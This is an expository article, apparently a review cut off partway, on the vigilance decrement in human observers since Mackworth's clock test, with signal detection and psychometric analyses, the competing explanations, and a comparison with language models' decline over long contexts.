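# Vigilance decrement in human monitoring and the decline of language models over long contexts

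## The clock test, the context window and the question that links them

The vigilance decrement is the fall in a person's detection of rare signals during a watch, an unbroken period of monitoring. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s, first in radar operators and later in people who control air traffic, inspect factory goods or monitor patients. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, use information less reliably when their input is long, when the information sits in an unfavourable position, or when similar text competes with it. Engineers often call the fall in performance with growing input "context rot". In both declines, a person or model that did well early in a long task misses things later. It is harder to say whether the two have similar underlying causes.

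### Mackworth's radar problem

During the Second World War, British aircraft patrolled the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. On each long flight, a radar operator watched a screen for the small blip a submarine would make. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, these operators had extensive training and obvious reasons to try hard, yet they missed more and more blips as the watch went on. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 1943 the air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

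Mackworth built a task that kept the monotony of the radar watch and removed nearly everything else. *Vigilance* (See, 2014) describes a dial with no scale or reference points, around which a black pointer moved 0.3 inches every second. Occasionally the pointer moved 0.6 inches instead, and the observer, alone in the room, pressed a key on noticing this signal. Because the dial had no marks, an observer who looked away during a double jump could not tell afterwards that it had happened.

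Accounts differ slightly on how often the double jumps occurred. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev's summary of Mackworth's 1948 paper, gives twelve in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about twelve per half-hour. Both figures may be right. Broadbent's *Perception and Communication* (1958) mentions that some intervals between signals were very much longer than others, and twelve signals within 20 minutes followed by ten minutes without any would fit both accounts. A rate of twelve every 30 seconds also circulates, but this must be a misprint for 30 minutes, because at that rate two in every five movements would be signals. At twelve per half-hour, about one movement in 150 was a signal, and the two-hour watch contained 48 signals.

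Mackworth found that people performed considerably better in the first half-hour of that watch than in any of the other three. The National Academies put the drop at about 10 percent after only 30 minutes, with a more gradual decline after that. The speed of the drop is more striking than its size, given how little work the task involved. Mackworth found the same pattern when people watched a simulated radar screen and when they listened to regular bursts of tone for an occasional longer one. Broadbent relates that after Mackworth reported his results, the air force sorted its records of submarine detections by time since the operator's watch began and found a similar rapid drop.

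### What restored performance and what did not

Mackworth then looked for ways to prevent the decline and found that rest worked. When two people alternated half-hour watches, performance stayed roughly level, so half an hour away from the dial was enough to undo the decline from half an hour of watching.

Mackworth also tried telephoning the observer one hour into a two-hour watch to ask for even better work in the time that remained. Detection returned to its full level, then faded over the next half-hour. Shalev notes, however, that having to wait for a call lowered overall performance until it came.

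The effect of feedback lasted longer. When a loudspeaker announced shortly after every signal whether the observer had caught or missed it, detection held up for the full two hours on both the clock test and the listening task. The stimulant benzedrine also kept performance level, but dummy tablets had no effect.

Telling observers to be more alert did not prevent the decline in detection. Mackworth gave some observers a second display, on which an aircraft would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals. Their detection declined just as it did in observers without these instructions.

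Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, summarize these results by saying that a salient interruption or feedback could reduce or remove the decrement, while urging the observer to be especially attentive had no effect. The summary is fair, but the telephone message was itself a form of urging. It differed from the danger-zone instruction in that it came during the watch and from another person, broke the monotony, and applied immediately, whereas the danger-zone observers had to remember an instruction for an hour and then act on it. Mackworth's conditions cannot show which of these differences mattered. Company alone may explain part of the effect. Broadbent reports that a later researcher, Fraser, failed to get the usual decline on the clock test, suspected that his own presence in the room was the reason, and confirmed on a different task that having the experimenter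 there improved performance sharply.

On Mackworth's simulated radar, performance declined steeply when the echo was dim but only a little when it was bright, so a long watch does not by itself guarantee a decrement. Whittenburg, Ross and Andrews kept observers busy for the entire session by giving them a second key to press for every ordinary jump, once a second. The decrement still appeared, so idleness does not explain it.

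### How a language model reads

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Its context is all the text it processes at one time: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and whatever the model has already written. The context window is the maximum length of the context, commonly hundreds of thousands of tokens in current commercial models and a million or more in some. From the context, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the computation again, so the model's input grows as it works.

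Most of these models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. Information moves from one token to another in a step called attention. Within a layer, the model multiplies each token's vector by three matrices and so obtains three new vectors, known as the query, the key and the value. To find how much token *i* should take from token *j*, it multiplies the query of *i* with the key of *j*, entry by entry, and adds up the results. It then divides by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in a key, which keeps the scores in a manageable range:

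s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

A function called softmax converts the scores into attention weights:

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 1)) + exp(s(i, 2)) + … + exp(s(i, i))]

Every attention weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights for each token *i* add up to 1. The layer multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results to get what token *i* receives from the context.

Because the weights must add up to 1, adding a token reduces the weights of the others. Suppose a model can attend to three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a fourth token is added that also scores 2, the first token's weight drops to 0.40, although its key and score have not changed. The same arithmetic applies in every unit, or head, that uses standard softmax attention. But a real model has many heads running in parallel in each of dozens of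 layers, so no single attention weight measures how far the output depends on a given sentence.

The sum in the softmax formula stops at *i*. This restriction, called causal masking, means that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The order of a document and a question therefore matters. If the question comes last, the model computes the document's vectors without using the question, and only the question's tokens and those after it can draw on both. If the question comes first, every token of the document can draw on it.

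Engineers also use "weights" to mean a model's parameters, the numbers in the matrices that produce queries, keys and values and in the rest of the network. Training sets the parameters and ordinary use doesn't change them, whereas attention weights depend on the context. The model therefore processes token 200,000 with the same parameters it had at token 200. If its work has become worse in between, the reason lies in how those parameters handle a longer and differently arranged context. In the clock test, by contrast, the observer changed while the dial looked the same after 90 minutes as after five.

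### Four quantities behind "as it goes on"

In everyday talk, people describe both declines by saying that performance gets worse as the job goes on, but at least four different quantities grow during a job.

| Quantity | Observer on the clock test | Language model | Who varies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Up to two hours | Plays no part in the computation, unless the text contains times | Researchers on human vigilance |
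| Number of items processed | 7,200 pointer movements in two hours | Records checked, questions answered, files edited | Researchers on human vigilance, through the event rate; some who study models at repetitive work |
| Total length of input | No close counterpart, since past jumps leave nothing on the dial | Tokens in the context | Researchers on language models |
| Distance between a fact and its use | Almost none for a signal; for the instructions, the time since the observer heard them | Tokens between the fact and the place where the model needs it | Researchers on language models |

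On Mackworth's clock the first two quantities rise together, because the pointer moves once a second. To separate them, researchers vary the event rate, which is the number of items, signals and non-signals together, that an observer must judge per minute. A half-hour watch contains 150 events at five a minute and 900 at 30 a minute. The National Academies report that detection is poorer at faster rates and that the decrement tends to be more pronounced. The quality of sustained attention falls at faster rates even when experimenters add signals to keep their share of the stream equal, so the effect is not due only to signals being a smaller share of a faster stream. Performance can therefore suffer more or less over the same half-hour, depending on how many events it contains. In Mackworth's rest condition, half an hour away from the dial helped people, so time since the start of the session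 is not harmful in itself.

Some experiments don't separate the quantities as well. In one by Fraser, which Broadbent describes, people watched a succession of circles and reported the occasional one that was too large. Their performance declined over the session when each circle was visible for one second, but not when it was visible for more than two. The slower version gave people longer to look at each circle and also showed fewer circles per minute, so we can't tell from the result which of the two helped.

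The fourth quantity, the delay between receiving a fact and using it, rarely appears in work on human vigilance. In the clock test, watchers must respond to a double jump at once, so there is no such delay. The danger-zone condition comes closest, because an hour passed between the instruction and its application. But Mackworth had no matching group who heard the same instruction just as the aircraft reached the zone, so the condition cannot measure the effect of delay.

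Experiments on language models can confound the length of the context with the distance between a needed fact and the question about it. In a 10,000-token context with the fact at token 1,000 and the question at the very end, the distance is about 9,000 tokens. Inserting 40,000 tokens of filler between the fact and the question raises the length to 50,000 tokens and the distance to about 49,000. Putting the same filler before the fact also raises the length to 50,000 but leaves the distance at about 9,000. An experimenter needs both arrangements to separate the effect of length from the effect of distance. The fact's position also complicates the comparison, because many models use the start and end of a context better than the middle.

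When a model checks 500 records one after another in one context, the number of records checked, the length of the context and the distance back to the original instructions all increase together. Giving each record a fresh context with its own copy of the instructions stops the length and distance from growing. Human observers have no equivalent, because they can rest but resting does not erase their experience of watching the dial.

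### Shared causes and shared remedies

Do the declines share a cause, and does a remedy for one also work for the other? The answers can differ. Short spells of work might help both a human observer and a model, even if the observer recovers during the breaks and the model just gets a shorter input. The declines could also have related causes but need different remedies, because an engineer can rewrite a model's context but can't edit what a person has experienced over the past hour.

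Half an hour of rest restored Mackworth's observers, but half an hour without activity changes nothing for a model, because its context and parameters stay exactly the same. The telephone call is harder to compare. Its nearest counterpart is a reminder added late in the context, which shortens the distance between an instruction and its use. Mackworth's call may have worked in a similar way, or it may simply have roused his observers. The answer depends on what causes the human decrement, and psychologists still disagree about that.

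## What changes in human detection during a long watch

Mackworth scored his observers on the share of double jumps they reported. That share can fall because the observer gets worse at telling a double jump from an ordinary one, which is a loss of sensitivity. It can also fall because the observer sees as well as before but wants more evidence before pressing the key, which is a stricter criterion, or because the observer lapses and briefly stops processing the display at all. The difference matters in practice because a brighter signal should help someone who has trouble telling signals apart, while someone who has grown reluctant to report may only need a reminder that misses are serious. Psychologists largely agree that the criterion becomes stricter during a watch, but since 1963 they have argued about whether sensitivity also declines.

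### How hits and false alarms separate sensitivity from criterion

Psychologists separate sensitivity from criterion with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each event gives the observer some amount of evidence for a signal, and that this amount varies even between identical events because perception is noisy. The evidence from signals and the evidence from non-signals form two overlapping bell curves. The observer sets a cutoff and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds it. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) give the usual definitions, in which sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves and the criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff.

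Researchers cannot observe these curves directly, but they can infer them from two proportions. The hit rate is the share of signals the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-signals the observer reports as signals.

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion to the point on a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that has that proportion of the curve to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.85) is about 1.04 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. The formulas can be derived by placing the centre of the non-signal curve at −d′/2, the centre of the signal curve at +d′/2 and the cutoff at c. The hit rate is the proportion of the signal curve above the cutoff, so z(hits) is d′/2 − c. Similarly, the false alarm rate is the proportion of the non-signal curve above the cutoff, so z(false alarms) is −d′/2 −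 c. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c. When c is 0, the cutoff is halfway between the two centres, and a higher c means a stricter criterion.

Suppose that hits fall from 0.85 to 0.70 over a watch. What the fall means depends on the false alarms.

| Situation | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 0.85 | 0.10 | 2.32 | 0.12 |
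| End, if mainly the criterion changed | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| End, if only sensitivity changed | 0.70 | 0.22 | 1.29 | 0.12 |
| End, if the observer lapsed on 18% of events | 0.70 | 0.08 | 1.91 | 0.43 |
| Start of a watch with few false alarms | 0.85 | 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.64 |
| End of that watch, false alarms stuck | 0.70 | 0.01 | 2.85 | 0.90 |

A stricter criterion lowers hits and false alarms together. If hits fall from 0.85 to 0.70 while false alarms halve from 0.10 to 0.05, sensitivity (d′) falls only slightly, from 2.32 to 2.17, and the criterion (c) rises from 0.12 to 0.56. If c stays at 0.12, the same fall in hits requires d′ to drop to 1.29, and false alarms more than double.

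When false alarms are already rare, a stricter criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity because the false-alarm rate has almost no room to fall. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01 at both ends of the watch, the same loss of hits makes d′ drop from 3.36 to 2.85. For d′ to stay at 3.36, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 440, and an experiment with 100 non-signals per period is too small to detect that change. Many observers will make no false alarms in either period. Since z(0) is minus infinity, the researcher then has to substitute a small number for the rate of zero. One common correction adds half an event to every count, which gives an observer with no false alarms in 100 non-signals a rate of about 0.005. The observer gets this same rate in both periods, however strict the criterion has become, so the fall in hits lowers d′.

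Mackworth's clock is an extreme case because an observer sees about 1,790 ordinary movements in half an hour, so one false alarm in that time is a rate of about 0.0006.

Lapses distort the calculation differently, because an observer who responds to nothing during a lapse loses hits and false alarms in the same proportion. Lapses on 18% of events would turn rates of 0.85 and 0.10 into 0.70 and 0.08. The formulas would give a lower d′ and a stricter criterion, although neither had changed while the observer was attending. Klein and Feltmate warn of this confusion. Observers also respond more slowly as a watch goes on, but that doesn't resolve the confusion, because a loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion should both slow responses.

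### Broadbent and Gregory against Mackworth and Taylor

At a symposium in 1961, Broadbent said he strongly suspected that performance fell during a watch because the criterion changed, while d′ stayed the same. Klein and Feltmate recount that the idea was so new that it had to be explained on a blackboard. One participant had seen people make more hits and fewer false alarms after a day's practice, and supposed that their criteria had become stricter. Broadbent disagreed, because a stricter criterion would have lowered both rates, so practice must have moved the signal and noise curves further apart.

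Two papers published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the effect of time on watch to a stricter criterion, although hits did not decline in their study. Jane Mackworth and Taylor had people watch a continuously moving clock hand and report brief pauses. They found that d′ fell, even in a forced-choice version, where observers had to say which alternative contained the signal and so could not withhold an answer out of caution. This is good evidence against a pure change of criterion but weaker evidence against lapses, because an observer who was not watching has to guess and will often guess wrong.

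Broadbent and Gregory ran another test in 1965, using a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and was occasionally a little brighter. Observers also said how sure they were after each flash, which gave hit and false-alarm rates at several cutoffs instead of one. Again d′ showed no decline. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that sensitivity might drop only in tasks that require difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate find this unlikely because Mackworth and Taylor had seen a decline at every difficulty they tried, with d′ between 1.0 and 3.0, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks fell in the middle of that range.

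Most of the results that followed supported Broadbent. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and varied the share of rows with one enlarged disk from 2% to 36%. The criterion became stricter over time, more so when signals were rare, but d′ did not change. A year later Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, and Kristofferson reviewed the field and counted more than ten studies without a decline in d′. The studies that consistently found a decline all used the continuous clock and were by Mackworth, Taylor or both.

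Jane Mackworth's later experiments helped to explain the conflict. In one, sensitivity (d′) to brighter flashes declined when the non-signals came quickly but not when they came slowly. In another, she found that d′ declined on a continuous clock but found no measurable decline on the jumping clock, the task Norman Mackworth had used in the work that started the field.

### Event rate and memory load

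By 1977 researchers were asking which tasks cause sensitivity to decline. Parasuraman and Davies sorted the published experiments by several features and found that two mattered, the event rate and whether the observer had to rely on memory. In what they called a simultaneous task, the observer has everything needed for the comparison at once, as when one of two lights is dimmer than the other. In a successive task, the observer compares each event with a remembered standard, as when both lights are dimmer than usual. Parasuraman and Davies concluded that sensitivity declined only in successive tasks with a high event rate, about one event every 2.5 seconds or faster, though even these tasks did not always cause a decline.

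Parasuraman tested the scheme in 1979. Four groups listened for three 15-minute blocks to sounds that came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Two groups had a simultaneous task, detecting a tone hidden in a burst of noise. The other two had a successive task, detecting a slightly louder tone in a series. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, as they would under a stricter criterion. Only the group with the successive task and the faster rate also showed a fall in d′.

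This comparison was flawed because only the simultaneous task required people to hear a sound through noise, so Parasuraman ran a second experiment with pairs of flashing lights. d′ fell when the signal was a dimming of both lights, but not when only one light dimmed or a small circle appeared inside one of them.

The scheme still predicts individual results rather loosely. Norman Mackworth's clock moved 60 times a minute, and observers had to remember the size of an ordinary jump, so it looks like a fast successive task. Yet Jane Mackworth found no decline with the jumping clock.

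See and three colleagues tested the taxonomy much more broadly in a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies, published between 1980 and 1992 and covering 138 separate conditions. For each condition, they took the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch and divided it by the typical size of the random error in that difference. The average effect was 0.71, and the great majority of conditions showed some decline. This is a standardized effect, not a drop of 0.71 in d′. It is not directly comparable with effect sizes that divide by the spread of scores between people, because its divisor leaves out stable differences between observers.

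Many of these declines occurred where the taxonomy had predicted none. Klein and Feltmate give averages for sensory tasks, in which the signal differs physically from other events. Fast successive tasks had an average effect of 0.72 across 45 conditions, but fast simultaneous tasks reached 0.74 across 30 conditions, and slow simultaneous tasks 0.91 across seven. See and colleagues separated sensory tasks from cognitive tasks, which use symbols such as digits, because research since about 1980 had suggested that the difference might matter. In their statistical model, the decline grew steeply with event rate for successive sensory tasks and simultaneous cognitive tasks, but shrank slightly for simultaneous sensory tasks and successive cognitive tasks.

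For two decades, this meta-analysis was the best evidence that people actually become worse at recognizing signals. But it relied on the measures used in the studies it combined, and false alarms are rare in many vigilance experiments. Averaging over 138 conditions reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that pushes most of them in the same direction.

### Thomson's look-alike words

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that modern vigilance tasks are so short or so easy that false alarms start near zero, which makes a stricter criterion look like a loss of sensitivity. To show this, they designed a task in which people would make more false alarms.

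*Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. Words appeared on a screen for a fifth of a second each, one every 1.3 seconds, and participants responded to four-legged animals such as "cougar" or "llama". Each block of 100 words contained ten of these signals. For one group, the other 90 were neutral words such as "apple" and "phone". For the other group, ten of those 90 were lures, animals without four legs, such as "canary" and "lobster". People often responded to lures by mistake, so the false-alarm rate was high enough that it could fall.

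When Thomson and colleagues counted all non-signals together, the usual measures showed both a stricter criterion and a loss of sensitivity. When they compared the signals with the lures alone, the criterion still became stricter, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. They concluded that there was little evidence for the usual explanation of the vigilance decrement as a loss of sensitivity.

Fraulini, Hancock and three colleagues at the University of Central Florida replied in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* (2017) that the lures had changed the problem. Neutral words, lures and signals produce three bell curves, with two possible cutoffs and three possible values of d′, so a value calculated from two of the three classes does not describe the observer's task. They also objected that participants did the task online for only 12 minutes, in a place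 of their own choosing, and that the task used words, while most evidence about sensitivity comes from sensory tasks. Finally, they argued that a lack of false alarms makes both c and d′ unreliable, so it cannot justify rejecting the evidence on sensitivity while keeping the evidence on the criterion.

This last objection is correct, but it supports their side less than it seems to. In the watch where false alarms stay at 0.01, if true sensitivity had remained at 3.36, the drop in hits to 0.70 would mean that c had risen by 0.51, from 0.64 to about 1.16. The formula shows a rise of only 0.26. In this example, rare false alarms therefore make half of the change in criterion look like a loss of sensitivity. The reverse error does not occur. But if the false-alarm rate really did stay at 0.01, the loss of sensitivity was also real, and we cannot tell from the two rates alone which happened.

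The same five researchers, Claypoole and colleagues, then repeated Thomson's experiment in a laboratory, with 130 students in private cubicles. Hits fell over the task as a whole, although in the group with lures they partly recovered after the third of five periods. The criterion became stricter. Sensitivity rose, both on the standard measures and in the comparison of signals with lures, so the critics' own experiment showed no loss of sensitivity either. They nevertheless advised against applying the lure measures to vigilance in general, with some reason. False alarms to lures dropped sharply, perhaps because people were still learning which animals to reject, and such learning could hide a decline. An 11-minute vocabulary task is also very different from a radar watch.

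Some of the older evidence was also weak because many researchers had used A′, an alternative to d′ that they believed made no assumptions about the shape of the curves. Klein and Feltmate report that when McCarley, Yamani and Gyles simulated observers with constant sensitivity, A′ declined as the criterion shifted away from neutral in either direction.

### What psychometric curves add

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate are two numbers, and two numbers cannot determine sensitivity, criterion, lapse rate and whatever the observer does during a lapse. The way out is to vary the strength of the signal and record how often people report one at each strength. The result, called a psychometric curve, is usually S-shaped. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, use a model of this kind:

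P(report) = (1 − λ) · Φ((x − κ) / τ) + λ · π

Here x is the strength of the event, κ is the observer's cutoff, and τ is the noise in the observer's judgement. The lapse rate is λ, and π is the chance that the observer guesses "signal" during a lapse. The function Φ is the inverse of z, so it turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion.

A stricter cutoff shifts the curve sideways, so people need a stronger signal before they report one. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because someone who isn't watching misses even the strongest signals. Misses on very obvious signals are therefore the best evidence of lapses. Guesses of "signal" during lapses raise the bottom of the curve. With a lapse rate of 0.10 and a guess rate of 0.20, the curve runs from 0.02 to 0.92 instead of from 0 to 1.

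McCarley and Yamani (2021) were the first to apply the method to the vigilance decrement, in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*. They compared the first and last blocks of a visual task in 99 young adults and found all three changes: a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. Thomson's criticism seemed not to apply to this loss of sensitivity, because the method does not depend on a single false-alarm rate.

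A reanalysis of data from 553 people soon cast doubt on it. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, fitted curves to results from an existing test in which people judge the direction of an arrow and respond differently when it sits slightly above or below its usual position. The criterion and the lapse rate changed, but sensitivity did not. An earlier analysis of the same data, based on A′, had found a highly significant decline in sensitivity.

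Román-Caballero and colleagues suggested that McCarley and Yamani's participants had to hold a standard in memory, and that this memory became less exact as the task went on. If so, d′ may fall in the fast successive tasks of Parasuraman's taxonomy even though people see and hear as well as before. This would still be a loss of sensitivity, because observers would be worse at telling signals from non-signals, but keeping a sample signal on the display might prevent it.

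Later experiments also weakened the case for a decline in sensitivity. They used McCarley and Yamani's type of task, in which people judged whether the gap between two small marks exceeded a set size. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, 2021) describes an online replication with 129 people. It found decisive evidence for more lapses, strong evidence for a stricter criterion and only "anecdotal" evidence, the weakest grade, for lower sensitivity. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered study in which criterion and lapses again accounted for most of the decrement.

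*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reported the most direct attempt to produce a loss of sensitivity and found decisive evidence against one. The experiment had 356 participants and used a fast rate of 40 events a minute and a display full of moving visual noise to make a decline likely. The paper also traced an apparent loss of sensitivity in an earlier study to a misspecified model. If a model has no guess rate, its curve has to start at zero, so the fitted curve becomes less steep when people sometimes guess "signal" on weak events. A change in guessing over the watch then looks like a change in sensitivity.

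*Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* later extended the approach to another task. Observers judged whether a mark's position came from a narrow or a wide distribution around the same midpoint, so they needed a cutoff on each side. Hits clearly fell over time. In the model, the fall came from a stricter criterion, lapses and a change in how observers guessed.

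Gyles, Yamani and McCarley found a less familiar pattern in a number task that asked people to imagine monitoring a computer network for attacks. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit readings appeared, averaging around 490 for normal activity and 510 for an attack. Over 12 minutes, the estimated lapse rate of the 180 participants rose from about 5% to 7%, and they became less likely to guess "attack" during a lapse. Their estimates of the average also became slightly more accurate. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the hit rate fell by about one percentage point. The participants' cutoff for reporting an attack did not shift. Gyles and colleagues think this was partly because the instructions had named 500 as the dividing line, which people could remember. On most watches, observers have no such number and must find a cutoff from experience.

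### Where the dispute stands

Even Fraulini and colleagues, who argue that sensitivity declines, call the shift towards a stricter criterion well established. According to Gyles and colleagues, this shift also appears to explain most of the decline in hits in the studies that used psychometric curves. Fewer experiments have found an increase in lapses, but they include sensory tasks, the number task and tests of response speed. Theories of the vigilance decrement differ on why the criterion and the lapse rate change.

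Researchers still disagree about whether sensitivity declines in some tasks, and in which ones. Klein and Feltmate accept that rare false alarms, lapses and guesses can each make sensitivity appear to decline when it has not, but they think it is unwarranted to rule out a real decline in every kind of watch. They want researchers to repeat the work behind the taxonomy with methods that avoid these errors. That seems right, because the old experiments cannot settle the question and the new ones cover only a few tasks. Most of the psychometric-curve experiments involved McCarley, Yamani or Gyles, and they often used the same pair of marks.

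Experiments suited to these measurements may also no longer resemble a watch. Skinner and Giesbrecht recommend a task in which pictures change every 0.8 seconds and observers look for the one in ten that stays for 1.12 seconds. Detection falls within about three minutes, so researchers could repeat the decline several times in a session. They could also use instructions or rewards to raise the number of false alarms. The psychologist Jerison had rejected a similar suggestion decades earlier. He thought the rarity of false alarms might mean that signal detection theory did not fit vigilance, and that forcing people to make more of them could remove what made the task worth studying. In the number task, one event in five was a signal and the watch lasted 12 minutes, compared with about one in 150 over two hours on Mackworth's clock.

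## Why human detection falls: the competing explanations

During a long watch, observers require more evidence before they report a signal, and they lapse more often. Some psychologists think this happens because watching uses up a limited capacity. Others think the capacity stays intact but observers direct it elsewhere, or that observers learn how rare the signals are. The cause matters in practice because an exhausted observer needs rest, while one who has learned to expect few signals may need to see more of them.

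### Depletion of a limited resource

According to Helton and Russell's *Rest is best* (2015), most vigilance researchers accept depletion as the explanation for the decline. Judging an event takes attention and working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds while a person uses it. On a watch the events keep coming, so observers use this capacity faster than it recovers and process later events less well. A harder task should therefore produce a steeper decline, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite several experiments in which it did. Rest should restore performance, and switching to a task with different demands should restore some of it.

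Helton and Russell tested this with brief breaks. They had 266 students watch an oval flash on a screen every 1.2 seconds and press a key if it was 25 millimetres from the centre instead of the usual 20. The task is hard enough for performance to decline within five minutes. Partway through, each student spent 1.76 minutes resting in front of a countdown, searching for the letter O among Ds and backward Ds, or carrying on with the ovals. Afterwards, measured sensitivity was slightly higher in the group that had rested and lower in the other two. Responses slowed by 18 milliseconds in the group that had rested, 33 in the group that had searched for letters and 70 in the group that had carried on.

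Other researchers had found that breaks do not always help. Helton and Russell suspected that people who don't know when a break will end keep watching for the task to resume, so they included the countdown.

A second experiment, with 521 students, added two memory tasks, one with letters and one with the positions of dots. The oval task involves both spatial memory and sustained attention, so Helton and Russell predicted that rest would help most, followed by letter memory, then dot memory and letter search in either order, and that continuing the oval task would be worst. Sensitivity and response times both followed the prediction. Two of the 120 possible orders of the five conditions fit it, so Helton and Russell put the probability of a chance match at 0.017.

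That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Mackworth had already shown that rest helps and carrying on doesn't, so the new part of the prediction was the order of the three tasks in between. Two of the six possible orders fit the prediction, so chance would produce a fitting order a third of the time. Also, the sensitivity measure, A′, can fall when only the criterion has changed. Still, people recovered more by looking at a countdown than by doing a new, more varied memory task, which is hard to explain if monotony causes the decrement.

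An older objection is that the theory is circular. Researchers infer from poor performance that the resource has run low, and then explain the poor performance by the low resource. In 1984 the psychologist David Navon compared resources to the stone in the folk tale about stone soup, where the stone adds nothing to the soup. To avoid the circularity, researchers need to measure the resource separately from performance. Helton and Russell point to blood flow in the brain, which declines along with detection during a watch. But blood flow could also decline because people are putting in less effort, for whatever reason.

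Another possible explanation is that active neurons run short of glucose during a long task. In a model described by Hemmerich and colleagues, nearby support cells hold a reserve, glycogen, for short bursts of extra work. This reserve might explain why low blood sugar has not always impaired sustained attention. In the model, the brain uses the reserve only when the task seems worth it. The model is hard to refute from behaviour alone because it could explain both a decline and a sudden recovery.

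Evidence from other species narrows the physiological explanations slightly. Rats and jumping spiders also show a decrement, so it doesn't require a human brain. Dolphins, which can sleep with one half of the brain at a time, have detected rare sounds for days with little or no decline, so a decrement is not inevitable in animals with nervous systems. These findings don't show which resource, if any, is depleted.

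### Boredom and mind wandering

According to underload theories, by contrast, detection falls because monitoring demands too little of people. They become bored with the monotonous task, begin to respond automatically, and turn their attention to their own thoughts. If so, a more varied or engaging task should reduce the decrement, and stray thoughts should become more common as detection falls.

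Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which people did better when they had a second task or when the targets varied more. Together with the experiments in which harder tasks made the decline steeper, these results suggest that both too little and too much demand can impair monitoring. One study found a pronounced decrement under low and high mental load and none under moderate load, but later work has not always reproduced the result.

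Researchers measure mind wandering with thought probes, in which they interrupt the task to ask people what they were just thinking about. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, Martínez-Pérez, Andreu and colleagues (2023) used 20 probes in an 18-minute task with 78 students. Digits appeared one at a time, and the students pressed a button for every digit except 3 or, in an easier version, every digit except 3 and 7. Some students also received a weak electric current over the left side of the forehead, which earlier studies had found to increase mind wandering.

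Reports of mind wandering rose from 34% of probes in the first half to 47% in the second. The current increased these reports, to 53% in the second half compared with 42% under a sham current, but had no detectable effect on the decline in performance. The students' success at holding back fell from 59% to 50% in the harder version of the task and stayed at about 65% in the easier one, but mind wandering did not differ reliably between the two versions. Martínez-Pérez and colleagues concluded that the rise in mind wandering and the decline in performance have separate causes, and that depletion explains the decrement better.

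In the harder version, one digit in nine called for restraint, compared with two in nine in the easier one, so the version the experimenters called more demanding also had fewer signals. The difference between versions may therefore have a simpler explanation, which is that the students missed more signals because they expected fewer. Students whose minds wandered more showed a somewhat steeper decline, but the correlation (r = −0.21) just missed statistical significance. A sample of 78 is too small to rule out a modest link.

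In *Advances in vigilance research* (2026), Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek describe a study by Schwartzman and colleagues that also supports the link, in which people's minds wandered more often as their performance declined, even over short periods. Lupiáñez and colleagues add that mind wandering may have benefits, including for memory and creative thinking, which would help to explain why people find it so hard to stop.

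### Constant capacity, weakening control

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015), in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, tried to reconcile depletion with mind wandering. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* sets out their theory as six claims. People have a finite capacity for attention, and whatever they use for stray thoughts is unavailable for the task. Stray thoughts are the mind's natural state, so they constantly draw capacity away from the task. Executive control, the ability to keep a goal in mind and resist distraction, keeps capacity on the task but weakens over time. People can daydream without making errors if the task doesn't need their whole capacity.

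The last claim could explain why performance held steady on the easier digit task even though mind wandering increased. The explanation is strained, though, because people who fail a third of the time do not seem to have much spare capacity.

Unlike the competing explanations, the theory predicts that executive control should decline along with detection. Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, tested this with data from 617 people who had worked for 33 minutes without a break. On most trials, people saw a row of five arrows and reported the direction of the middle one. They were slower and less accurate when its neighbours pointed the other way, and the researchers took a larger difference to mean weaker executive control. The rare signals came on a fifth of trials, when the middle arrow sat clearly out of line and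 people had to press a different key.

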